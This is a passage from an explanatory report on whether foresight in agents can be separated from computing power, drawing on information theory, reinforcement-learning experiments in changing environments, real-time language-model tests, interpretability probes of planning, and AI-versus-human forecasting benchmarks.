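If V contains every possible method, this equals Shannon's mutual information.

Suppose someone tosses two coins and switches on a lamp if they match. Together, the coins carry 1 bit of information about the lamp. An observer who can look at only one coin has no usable information, because the lamp is as likely to come on after heads as after tails. If a helper compares the coins first and writes "same" or "different" on a card, the observer can get the full bit from the card. The helper's computation has increased the usable information, although under the data processing inequality computation cannot increase Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example, since a reader learns almost nothing from an encrypted message and a lot from the decrypted one.

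Evolution and training fill the helper's role for the systems in earlier sections. *E. coli* cannot work out that warmth comes before a loss of oxygen, but it inherited a link that lets it use warmth as a cue.

V-information can also be easier to estimate than Shannon's measure, which is very hard to estimate for data with many variables, such as images or text. Xu and colleagues proved that one can estimate V-information from samples with a known margin of error if V is not too complex. The measure is still in use, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes it as useful for putting a wide range of comparisons on a common scale in bits.

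Finzi and colleagues proposed another measure, which separates what an observer can learn from what looks random to it. Among all programs that run within a time limit, they take the one that minimises

length of the program + average number of bits needed to encode the data with it

The program's length is the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure an observer with that much time can find in them. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which the observer has to treat as noise. The output of a pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity for a fast program, which has to treat nearly all of it as noise.

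They tested the idea with cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict, from a random starting row of 64 cells, what the row would look like after 48 steps. They used three rules, which differ only in the colour they assign to each combination:

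| Rule | How training went | Structure found (epiplexity) | Apparent noise (time-bounded entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model soon predicted almost perfectly | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | Low | High |
| 54 | The model kept improving with more computation | High | Medium |

Shannon's measure doesn't distinguish these rules, because the starting row always determines the later one completely. But extra computation soon stopped helping under rule 15, kept helping under rule 54 and never helped under rule 30.

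The result for rule 30 depends on the kind of observer as well as on its computing power. Working out 48 steps for 64 cells takes 3,072 small updates, which an ordinary computer finishes in well under a second. A programmer who knew the rule could write a short program that predicted every row perfectly with far less computation than the training took. Finzi and colleagues estimated their measures with neural networks because no one can search through all programs, so their estimates also reflect what is hard for such networks to learn. In another experiment, with only eight steps of rule 30, a network reached the best possible prediction but did worse when it had to work out the earlier row from the later one. Mutual information is the same in both directions, but predicting in one direction can be much harder for a limited observer.

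V-information is closer to a measure of foresight than epiplexity is, because one can choose the later condition as the outcome Y. Epiplexity doesn't itself measure foresight, since a program can contain a lot of structure unrelated to the condition an agent needs to foresee. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity does not indicate whether the structure is relevant to a particular task.

### Available bits and usable bits

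How far foresight can be separated from computing power depends on the gap between the bits the past provides and the bits an observer can use. The table compares four signals, including a pseudorandom string of which the observer has already seen a few hundred bits.

| Signal | Available bits about the next step | Bits a fast program can use | What would improve the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
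| Fair coin | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| On-off signal | 0.53 | 0.53 | Nothing |
| Pseudorandom string, seed unknown | 1 | About 0 | The seed, or an impossible amount of computation |
| Pseudorandom string, seed known | 1 | 1 | Nothing |

The number of available bits is strictly separate from computing power, because it is a property of the signal and no observer can change it. But it is only an upper limit on anticipation. The number of usable bits depends on computing power whenever the two columns differ, and nobody can then measure those bits without specifying what the observer can compute.

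A weaker separation also applies to usable bits. Two agents with the same computing power have the same V, but they may choose different methods from it, so one may use nearly all the bits its computing power allows and the other very few. The device that stored the state from four steps ago had enough memory for 0.53 bits but got 0.08. Such an agent needs to choose better what to remember or compute, and a bigger computer would not by itself improve that choice.

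In the retina and chemotaxis experiments, cells came fairly close to a theoretical limit with modest machinery, but the researchers had chosen signals simple enough for them to calculate that limit. Nobody can calculate it for a stock market or a conversation. If an agent predicts either of them badly, an observer cannot tell from the bits alone whether it lacks information, computing power or a good method. An experimenter can avoid this problem by building an environment with known rules, as Palmer and colleagues did with the moving bar, and giving the same data to agents with the same computing power.

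## Do artificial agents with equal computing power differ in foresight?

Several experiments with artificial agents come close to the third test of separation, which looks for differences in anticipation at equal computing power. Most compare an agent that forecasts a change with one that adapts only after it happens. The researchers rarely held computation exactly equal, because they mainly wanted to build better agents. A fair interpretation of each comparison therefore depends on whether the agents had the same network size, amount of training, or computation per decision.

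### Forecasting a policy's score

In a non-stationary environment, an agent that learns only from past rewards is always tuned to conditions that have already begun to disappear. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, tried to remove this lag with an algorithm called Prognosticator. It does not forecast the environment itself, only how well a policy would score in it:

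1. The agent plays a few episodes (an episode is one complete run, such as a day of medical treatment). It records each action it took and how likely it was to take that action.
2. For a candidate policy, it estimates the score the policy would have earned in each past episode, by reweighting the recorded rewards. If the candidate would have been twice as likely to take the recorded actions, the reward that followed them counts double.
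3. It fits a curve to these estimated scores and extends the curve over the next few episodes.
4. It adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the extended part of the curve. After repeating steps 2 to 4 a number of times, it plays the next episodes with the resulting policy.

Suppose the curve is a straight line through four past episodes, with scores s₁ to s₄. The forecast for the fifth episode is then

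forecast = −0.5·s₁ + 0·s₂ + 0.5·s₃ + 1·s₄

A policy that would have scored 10, 9, 8 and 7 in the four episodes so far has a forecast of 6, while one that would have scored 0, 2, 4 and 6 has a forecast of 8. Prognosticator therefore prefers the second policy, although it would have done worse in every episode. This is possible because Prognosticator gives old scores negative weight, so a high score long ago makes a policy's trend look worse and lowers its forecast. An algorithm that only averages past scores could never choose the second policy over the first.

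Chandak and colleagues compared Prognosticator with two reactive algorithms. FTRL-PG looks for the policy that would have done best over all past episodes, while ONPG adjusts its policy using only the latest ones. The agents had to set insulin doses for a simulated diabetic whose sensitivity to insulin drifted, recommend products to customers whose interests changed with the seasons, and reach a moving goal. When nothing changed, FTRL-PG did best in two of the three tasks. As the changes came faster, both reactive algorithms soon fell behind. One version of Prognosticator, which gives more weight to the most informative past episodes, continued to perform well in all three tasks. A simpler version did no better than FTRL-PG at the insulin task because its estimates of past scores were too noisy to show a trend.

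Prognosticator and FTRL-PG use nearly equal computation. Both store all past episodes and go through them repeatedly, and Prognosticator's only extra work is to fit a curve with at most seven coefficients. ONPG does much less work, since it makes one pass over the latest episodes and then discards them. The match with FTRL-PG is not perfect, because Chandak and colleagues tried 2,000 settings for each algorithm in each task and reported the best. These settings included the number of passes over the data, which could differ by a factor of three, and in one task the size of the network. Such differences are unlikely to explain a gap that widens as conditions change faster, so the experiment passes the third test about as well as any.

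Prognosticator passes this test only for one kind of change. The algorithm assumes that every policy's score varies smoothly and that the agent's own actions do not influence how the environment changes. The conditions here changed in cycles, which suits the wave-shaped curves that Prognosticator fits. It could not anticipate a sudden break.

### Predicting the next episode's conditions

*Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) describes LILAC, an agent that forecasts the conditions themselves. After each episode, one network compresses the record of the episode into a short list of numbers that describes the hidden conditions, such as wind strength. A second network, which has a memory, predicts the list for the next episode. The policy receives this prediction and the current state, so it can adjust to the predicted conditions from the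 first step of the episode.

In one task, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target it could not see. Between episodes, the target moved half a radian (about 29 degrees) around a circle with a radius of 0.1. LILAC learned to reach it. A standard algorithm, SAC, mixed the experience from all episodes and settled on an average behaviour. For an agent that does not know where on the circle the target is, the best compromise is to go to the centre and always miss by 0.1.

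LILAC also earned higher and more stable rewards than the other algorithms in tasks with changing winds, payloads and target speeds. One of these algorithms, PPO, learned only an average policy even after 10 million steps of experience. When Xie and colleagues varied the target's movement from 0.2 to 0.8 radians per episode, LILAC's performance hardly changed.

LILAC and SAC had decision networks of the same size, but LILAC had extra networks for describing and predicting conditions. SLAC is a closer match to LILAC because it also infers hidden conditions, though it has to do so afresh from the first steps of each episode. Its networks for deciding and for interpreting experience were the same size as LILAC's, but it lacked the predicting network. Xie and colleagues do not report total computation. When the target was fixed, LILAC only matched SAC, so the extra networks brought no general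 advantage.

The experiment also lacked an agent that treated the next episode as if it would be like the last. On the circle, an arm that went to the previous target would miss by 2 × 0.1 × sin(0.25), or about 0.05, half as much as one that went to the centre. Some of LILAC's advantage over SAC could therefore come from remembering the last episode rather than predicting the next.

### How long to train before acting

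An agent's environment may change while it trains. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a robot that has ten seconds to learn to reach a moving box. Each update of its policy takes one second. If the robot observes the box every second, it can predict the next position well but has time for only one update between observations. If it observes the box every three seconds, it can make three updates but predicts the next position less accurately. The best training time depends on how fast the environment changes. If the environment never changes, then according to the paper's theory, the agent should spend all the available time on training.

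Their method, ProST, forecasts the changing condition, uses the forecast to model the environment at the next episode, and trains a policy inside that model. The researchers tested it on three simulated robots whose desired direction of movement kept changing, at five artificial speeds and in two patterns taken from real data. MBPO, a reactive algorithm, is the most useful comparison because it also trains a policy inside a learned model, but one of the environment as it has been. ProST scored higher than MBPO in 19 of the 21 cases. For Half-Cheetah, a running robot, the difference was small at the artificial speeds, where both algorithms scored between −25 and −19. On the real-data patterns, ProST scored 84 and 77, against −41 and −29 for MBPO.

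Forecasting one number with a standard statistical method, as ProST does, takes almost no computation. The two algorithms may therefore have used similar amounts, but Lee and colleagues designed the comparison to test the forecast and not to equalize computation.

Their results also show that forecasting does not always make up for other weaknesses. The simpler version of Prognosticator, which anticipates but has no model of the environment, scored between −85 and −76 on Half-Cheetah, and the reactive MBPO beat it in all seven cases. MBPO trains several neural networks to imitate the environment and probably uses far more computation. A reactive agent with a good model can evidently do better than an agent that forecasts its own score poorly.

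In another experiment, Lee and colleagues varied how much the agent trained between episodes, from 38 to 190 updates, while the environment kept changing at the same speed. Of the five amounts they tried, 152 updates gave close to the best result. Beyond some point, an agent with a fixed processor can train more between episodes only by relying on older information.

### Networks that decide too late

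The same problem affects single decisions. Researchers usually test agents in environments that wait for each action, as a chess opponent does. But a car or a falling Tetris piece keeps moving while the agent computes, so a slower network acts on older information.

Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, divided the reward that such an agent loses into three parts. It loses some because it is still learning, some because it does nothing useful between decisions, and some because the state has changed by the time its action takes effect. They proved that in the worst case, the loss from delay grows at least in proportion to

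1 − p^n

where n is the number of time steps a decision takes. The number p measures how predictable the environment is. It is the probability of the likeliest next state, taken at the point where that probability is lowest. If p is 1, everything that happens during the delay is predictable and the delay need not cost anything.

The researchers ran networks of different sizes on single processor cores, with games that advance about 60 frames a second. The last column of the table is illustrative and assumes that each frame goes as expected 99% of the time.

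| Parameters in the network | Frames per decision | Seconds | Chance that everything went as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 0.08 | 95% |
| 10 million | 8 | 0.13 | 92% |
| 100 million | 70 | 1.2 | 49% |
| 1 billion | about 596 | 10 | 0.25% |

Riemer and colleagues removed the idle time by running many copies of the network with staggered starts, so that one copy finished and acted at every frame. The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the decision time, so the largest network would need about 600. The extra computing power lets the agent act more often, but each action is still based on a picture that is ten seconds old.

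The Tetris and Atari experiments measured the effect of timing alone by imposing the delays of the larger networks on the same small network of a million parameters, so the agents differed only in when their actions took effect. In Tetris, each agent first learned from one game played by a person and then played 2,000 games. When a single copy of the network decided at a time, no agent with the delay of a million-parameter network or larger did better than random play. Staggered copies kept the score much higher, even with the delay of a billion-parameter network.

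The delay affected the staggered agents differently depending on the game. In the Atari game Boxing, where the opponent moves unpredictably, agents could hardly stay at a human level with a delay. In Krull, which is more predictable, they surpassed human players despite a significant delay. By training with the delay, they had learned to choose actions suited to the moment when those actions would take effect, which is a form of anticipation.

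This design leaves out any gain a larger network might get from making better decisions. Riemer and colleagues also tested full-size networks on Tetris and saw the same general trend, but all their agents played far below human level. They expect that delay would hurt more skilled agents more than it hurt these.

These are the clearest cases of more computation worsening timing, but they concern scale, not speed. A processor ten times as fast would cut the billion-parameter network's delay from ten seconds to one. Speed and scale are both forms of computing power, but they have opposite effects on timing when the environment keeps changing during the computation. Anyone who claims that foresight is separate from computing power therefore has to specify which of the two they mean.

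### A shortcut for new information

A network's design can also reduce the delay. In *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025) run all of a network's layers at once, each processing an observation from a different moment, like stations on an assembly line. If each of six layers takes one time step, the network can act at every step, but each action depends on an observation from six steps earlier.

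Anokin and colleagues' remedy is to add connections that skip layers, so that the newest observation reaches the output through only one layer while older ones pass through more. The network reacts roughly to what has just happened and processes older observations more thoroughly. In a maze, for example, the walls don't move, so the agent can choose a route from an old observation and needs the newest one only to locate itself. They also give the network its own recent actions, since an agent cannot work out the present from an old observation without knowing what it has done since.

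They tested the design on simulated robots, simplified Atari games and small mazes. In many of these environments, it did about as well as an imaginary agent that computes its actions instantly, as long as each layer ran quickly enough. Ordinary networks with the same time per layer did worse. The extra connections may need some computation, so the networks are only roughly matched in computing power, but the difference in performance comes mostly from the order in which information passes through the network.

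### Language models on a running clock

Large language models decide slowly, and since 2025 researchers have built many tests in which the environment keeps changing while the model decides. Running the same model once with the environment paused while it decides and once without the pause holds the network constant, unlike comparing different models.

*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) used simulated disasters in which an agent has to rescue valuable objects, and converted the time spent on each decision into steps of the simulation. Counting this time reduced the share of value rescued by an average of 0.12 for GPT-3.5, the smallest loss among the language models, and by 0.41 for the much stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the largest. Simple rule-based agents lost almost nothing because they decide almost instantly. The best overall result, 0.44, came from combining a fast planner that keeps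 the agent moving with a language model that checks its choices in the background.

In *Beyond Scaling* (2026), the ranking of models in turn-based play reversed when they had to play in real time, and long deliberation became a disadvantage. GLM-4.6, a strong model running on highly optimised hardware and software, was an exception and did well in both settings. Faster computation let it keep the benefit of its reasoning, which supports the distinction between speed and scale.

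In the most recent tests, delay again hurt performance, but it is less clear that small models benefit from real-time conditions. *ROAR* (2026) tested language models with vision in a multiplayer shooting game. Every model's average score fell in real time, and cooperation suffered most. Two small models, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-4 E4B, kept or slightly improved their scores in the competitive levels. This doesn't necessarily mean they became better at deciding in real time, because their opponents had slowed down too, and a player's score can rise in a contest if its play worsens less than its opponents' does.

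Answering faster helps only if the decisions remain good enough. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) compressed models to make them answer faster. In simulated high-frequency trading, moderate compression raised the daily yield, but heavy compression lowered it because the decisions became too poor.

An agent can therefore score badly in real time because its decisions are late, because they are poor, or both. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) measured the losses from late and poorer decisions separately for small, fast networks in a game and on a simulated conveyor belt. On one computer, the two losses were about equal. On the conveyor, a default action replaced any decision that missed its deadline, so better judgement could not have helped after that point. Tests that pause the environment while the agent decides do not measure the loss from lateness.

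*The World Won't Wait* (2026) calls the time between an observation and the resulting action the "action age". It proposes that a strong but slow model review games while they are paused and write instructions, which a faster model then follows in later games without consulting it again. The slow model's reasoning is therefore computation done before those later games, like the training in the board games that Jones studied.

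Some of these failures come from slowness rather than poor foresight. A model may predict an enemy's path perfectly but finish the prediction after the enemy has passed. However, an agent that accounts for its decision time can choose an action that will suit conditions when it takes effect, as Riemer and colleagues' agents learned to do in Krull. A slow model that does not allow for its own delay lacks a kind of foresight that a larger network would not automatically supply.

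### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The agents discussed so far differ in behaviour, but researchers can also look inside a trained network to see whether it prepares for later steps. The puzzle game Sokoban suits this because the player must push boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, trained networks to play Sokoban by trial and error, without giving them a model of the game or a search procedure. A network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 0.01 points at every step. A myopic player would always take the 1 point, even if the box then blocked the way for the others. Their network, which updates an internal memory several times before each move, played very well. It solved more levels when it had to stand still at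 the start, which gave it more time to compute before moving. An agent that plans would be expected to behave this way, but behaviour alone could not establish whether the network was planning.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) used probes to examine a network of this design. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. To train one, researchers run the network through many games, record its activity at each step, and pair each record with the fact in question. If a simple probe then predicts the fact correctly in new games, the network's activity contains that fact in an accessible form.

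Bush and colleagues used probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the player would later step onto it and from which side, and whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions traced a route before the player had taken it. The plan seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's activity at particular squares to represent a different plan. The player followed the new plan, which is strong evidence that the plan guided its moves.

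### Chess moves and rhymes

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did similar work on a network from the Leela Chess Zero project that chooses moves without search. They ran the network on two slightly different positions and copied its activity on a single square from one run to the other. In many tactical positions, copying the activity on the square where a piece would land two moves later strongly affected the network's choice of move, which suggests that the network uses that activity to choose. A probe could also predict that later move with 92% accuracy.

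*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the method and found that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The network also seemed to consider several possible sequences of moves instead of just one. How far ahead it looked varied greatly between positions, so no single number describes its horizon.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an Anthropic study of the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, found that the model can choose a rhyme before it starts a line, even though it writes one word at a time. Researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended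 in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The chosen word affected the words before it as well as the rhyme, as a plan would.

### What a count of steps leaves out

These methods can estimate how many steps ahead an agent looks, but the estimate is easy to misread. If a Sokoban player enters a corridor ten squares long with no side doors, a probe could correctly predict its position ten steps later, although the player needs no foresight to keep walking. To rule this out, researchers have to choose situations in which the later step does not simply follow from the present one, and check that a probe does worse when given only the raw board or an untrained network.

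A network can also represent a later move without having worked out the consequences. Chess players recognise common combinations from memory, and a network may similarly store a three-move pattern. Its activity would then represent the third move, and changing that activity could change its choice, but the network might fail to find a good move in an unfamiliar position that requires the same number of moves. Jenner and colleagues say they do not know exactly how the look-ahead works. They also selected unusually complex positions, where look-ahead was most likely to appear, and note that chess may favour it more than other tasks do.

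Probes can also miss foresight, because a network may hold information about the future in a form that a simple probe cannot read, or spread it across parts that the researchers did not examine. A negative result therefore does not set an upper limit on how far ahead the network looks. Even when a network does look ahead, this may not determine what it does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that a chess network's learned expectations can override its look-ahead.

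None of these studies compares two networks of equal computing power, one with look-ahead and one without. The closest comparison is between different stages of a single network's training, because the network performs the same number of operations per move throughout. Bush and colleagues found that the Sokoban network began to form plans at about the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra computation before moving. The early and late versions pass the third test at run time, although the late version has had more training. Extra run-time computation could not improve the early version's play because it had not yet learned a way of planning that could use it.

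## Across people and AI models, does forecasting skill come apart from general ability and scale?

The fourth test of separation is whether foresight and computing power vary independently across many systems. A single Sokoban network or slime mould can't show this, so researchers measure many people or AI models on foresight and on either general ability or training computation. They then calculate how much of the variation in foresight the other measure doesn't explain. Most of the data concern forecasting, which is only one part of anticipation but is easy to score.

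### What general ability leaves unexplained

Suppose forecasting scores and general ability correlate at 0.6 across 100 systems, which leaves 64% of the variation in forecasting unexplained. Some of that 64% is luck. If the forecasting test has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 20% of the variation in its scores is random, the real differences in forecasting that general ability does not explain come to

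0.8 − 0.6² = 0.44

or 44% of the variation. Random errors in the ability test lower the correlation, which makes this share look larger than it is.

AI models present further difficulties. Models from one company share data and methods, so twenty models may count as only five or six independent cases. Companies often keep their training computation secret. Benchmarks of general ability may also require the same reading and reasoning as forecasting tests, so scores on the two could correlate even if looking ahead were a separate skill.

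### Forecasters in a tournament

In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project was the most accurate in each of the first two years. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 of the project's volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions. One question was whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012.

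They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Their version runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who always spread the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53, and the volunteers averaged 0.30. The volunteers' accuracy was consistent across questions, with a reliability of 0.88, so luck explains little of the difference between them.

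The table shows how strongly various measures correlated with accuracy. The shares overlap, so they don't add up to the combined figure.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence tests, combined | 0.22 | 5% |
| Political knowledge, combined | 0.22 | 5% |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 1% |
| Training in probability | 0.17 | 3% |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | 9% |
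| Time spent deliberating | 0.30 | 9% |
| Frequency of updating forecasts | 0.49 | 24% |
| All of these together | 0.64 | 41% |

By the calculation above, about 83% of the variation (0.88 − 0.05) consisted of stable differences in accuracy that the intelligence tests did not explain. Correcting for errors in those tests would lower the figure by only a few percentage points.

The volunteers, however, all had at least a bachelor's degree, and they scored about as well as MIT students on a short reasoning test. In a more varied population, intelligence would probably predict forecasting accuracy better than it did here. Similarly, height matters a great deal for who becomes a professional basketball player, even though it is a poor guide to which professionals score the most.

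Intelligence also differs from computing power. Deliberation time is closer to what this report calls run-time computation, and it predicted accuracy somewhat better than intelligence did.

Updating was the best predictor of accuracy, but part of its advantage came from reacting to news. A forecast revised the day before the deadline draws on more information than one made three months earlier, and the scores averaged both. When Mellers and colleagues counted only each person's first forecast on a question, the link between updating and accuracy disappeared, but the other predictors' links to accuracy remained strong.

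Training and teamwork are better evidence about causes because the researchers assigned people to them at random, so the groups should have been about equally intelligent on average. The training taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for errors such as wishful thinking. Those who received it forecast better, which meets the third test of separation (differences in anticipation at equal computing power) if we ignore the small amount of prior computation that training involves. Teams are a less clear case because each had about 15 members, so a team treated as a single system has the computing power of about 15 brains.

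Practice may also weaken the link with intelligence. One intelligence test correlated with accuracy at 0.22 over the first 50 questions but only 0.10 over the last 50. The project put the top 2% of its forecasters, who became known as superforecasters, into elite teams. Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, concluded that they were "partly discovered and partly created".

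### Forecasts by language models

Testing AI models on past events can overstate their forecasting skill, because the outcomes may be in their training data. Developers state when a model's training data end, but the date can be inaccurate, and later training may add newer information. A model with web search can also retrieve articles written after the event. These leaks probably make forecasting skill look more dependent on scale than it is, since newer models tend to have both more training computation and more recent data.

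Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, avoided the problem by using only questions about events that had not yet happened. Every two weeks, their system releases 1,000 questions. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Others come from datasets such as stock prices or counts of protests, with forecasts due for dates from a week to ten years ahead. The score is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% therefore scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. (For a yes-or-no question, this is half of what the same forecast would have scored in the IARPA tournament.)

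In the first round, superforecasters scored 0.096 (lower is better), members of the public 0.121, and the best of the 17 language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. Across the models, accuracy correlated at 0.68 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, and at 0.67 with the logarithm of training computation. On the trend line, ten times as much training computation went with a score about 0.028 lower, slightly more than the gap between the public and the superforecasters.

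A correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, but this estimate is very rough. The reported p-value of 0.046 implies a sample of only about nine models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anything from almost zero to 0.9. Karger and colleagues also had to estimate some of the training computation themselves. Their projection of the computation a model would need to match superforecasters has a margin of error spanning a factor of nearly 900.

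Some of the unexplained variation is statistical noise rather than a separate talent for forecasting. The 95% confidence interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran from 0.099 to 0.146, much wider than the differences among the leading models. The data are consistent with either a strong or a fairly weak link between scale and foresight.

### Parity with superforecasters

Models have improved a great deal since then. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. On market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute, which runs ForecastBench,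 warns that its superforecaster data date from 2024 and that comparing them with newer forecasts requires statistical extrapolation. Failing to find a difference is also weaker evidence of parity than showing that the two are equal.

The market questions are also weak because many systems see the current market price, which already contains the foresight of the people who traded. A system can copy that price with hardly any computing power or foresight of its own. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received. Good Judgment, a firm built around superforecasters, has an interest in the result, but an independent analysis is consistent with it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the price. None had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters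 tested, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

Seventeen systems ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard for dataset questions, which have no market price to copy. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks language models may have an advantage because these questions reward looking up a lot of data and calculating how often something has happened before, both of which computing power helps with directly.

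Forecasting skill may not be a single ability in these models. In the first round of ForecastBench, they did especially badly at estimating how likely two events were to happen together. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that earlier models also did much worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Anticipation depends heavily on conditional forecasts. For example, a householder deciding whether to wrap the pipes needs to know how likely they are to burst with and without wrapping, and a general forecast of burst pipes in the town doesn't provide that.

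### What a cheap winning bot proves

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars on computing power and data. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

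Liang's budget paid for building the bot. If the bot calls on large commercial models, as most do, it also relies on earlier computation that cost the models' developers far more. The result suggests that bot builders with access to similar models can get different amounts of foresight from them, but a seasonal cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered no more than the next four months.

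A larger contest gives a better idea of what the model itself contributes. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a 2026 tournament with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Metaculus also ranked 65 bots of its own that used the same prompt, scoring each by how much better it forecast than the others. These are some of their average scores:

| Model | Score with more reasoning | Score with less or none |
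|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.3 | Not in the top 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.6 | 6.5 |

More run-time computation seems to have helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, although each score has a margin of error of about three points. GPT-5.1 ranked above its successor, GPT-5.2, but that could also be due to chance.

In the full tournament, GPT-5.1 was the only one of Metaculus's own bots in the top 20. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots. Their advantage probably came from scaffolding, the software around a model that searches for information, prompts the model and combines its answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites an estimate that good scaffolding is worth nine months of progress in the underlying models.

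Bots that share a model often use different amounts of computation, so differences in their foresight may partly reflect computing power. The winning bot, GreeneiBot2, runs several research processes in parallel and combines repeated forecasts, so it uses far more computation per question than a bot with a single prompt. It may also find more information. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) argues that effective search is probably the most important part of forecasting. But when Metaculus gave eleven bots the same model and different search tools, their scores differed by no more than chance could explain. A fair comparison of scaffolds would have to fix the number of operations per question and give every bot the same documents.

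Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, makes the strongest case for computing power. It argues that people use judgement largely as a substitute for analysis that would take them too long. An AI can do a week of a person's research in half an hour, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed analysis, even if its judgement is worse. If that is right, people and machines can reach similar accuracy by different methods, and the machines' method depends on speed.

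People still had a small advantage in the spring tournament. Nine of ten professional forecasters beat every individual bot on the 99 questions both groups answered. The best bots, as a team, had clearly lost to the professionals in 2025, but this time the difference was not statistically significant.

### Does foresight form its own factor?

Psychologists use factor analysis to find out whether scores on many tests depend on a few underlying abilities. If people who do well on one test usually do well on the others, psychologists attribute the shared variation in scores to a common factor. Tests of foresight would form a factor of their own if they correlated with one another more strongly than a general factor could explain.

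Mellers and colleagues found some evidence of a common forecasting skill in people. Those who forecast well on one region, type of question or length of time tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for much of the variation. This consistency doesn't show that forecasting skill is separate from general ability.

Most analyses of AI models find a strong general factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), it accounted for 65.6% of the variation in 12 tests, although the researchers needed a second factor for reading, writing and knowledge to fit the data acceptably. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) instead found three factors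 across 29 models: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

None of these studies reports a factor for planning or forecasting, but this is only weak evidence against one, because factor analysis can't detect an ability that the tests don't measure. The researchers used standard benchmarks rather than tests for foresight.

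A large general factor may also come from comparing models of very different scale. Height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged three to fifteen because both increase with age, but the correlation is probably much weaker among ten-year-olds. Old and new language models differ in size, data and training, so abilities that developers could improve separately may still rise together. The volunteers in the IARPA tournament were more like the ten-year-olds, so the difference between their correlation of 0.22 and the models' 0.67 doesn't show that foresight depends more on general ability in machines than in people.

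A method from research on creativity could also work for foresight. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains and found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation in scores. After the researchers removed the variation that a measure of fluid reasoning could predict, one factor still accounted for 76.8% of what remained. That percentage describes how well the remaining scores agree with one another, not how large they are, so it doesn't mean that creativity is three-quarters independent of reasoning. The scores might also agree because of some general ability that the reasoning measure missed. To apply the method to foresight, a researcher could test models on forecasting questions, puzzles like Sokoban and tasks whose rules are about to change, then remove the effects of both reasoning and training computation.

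### Long tasks and long plans

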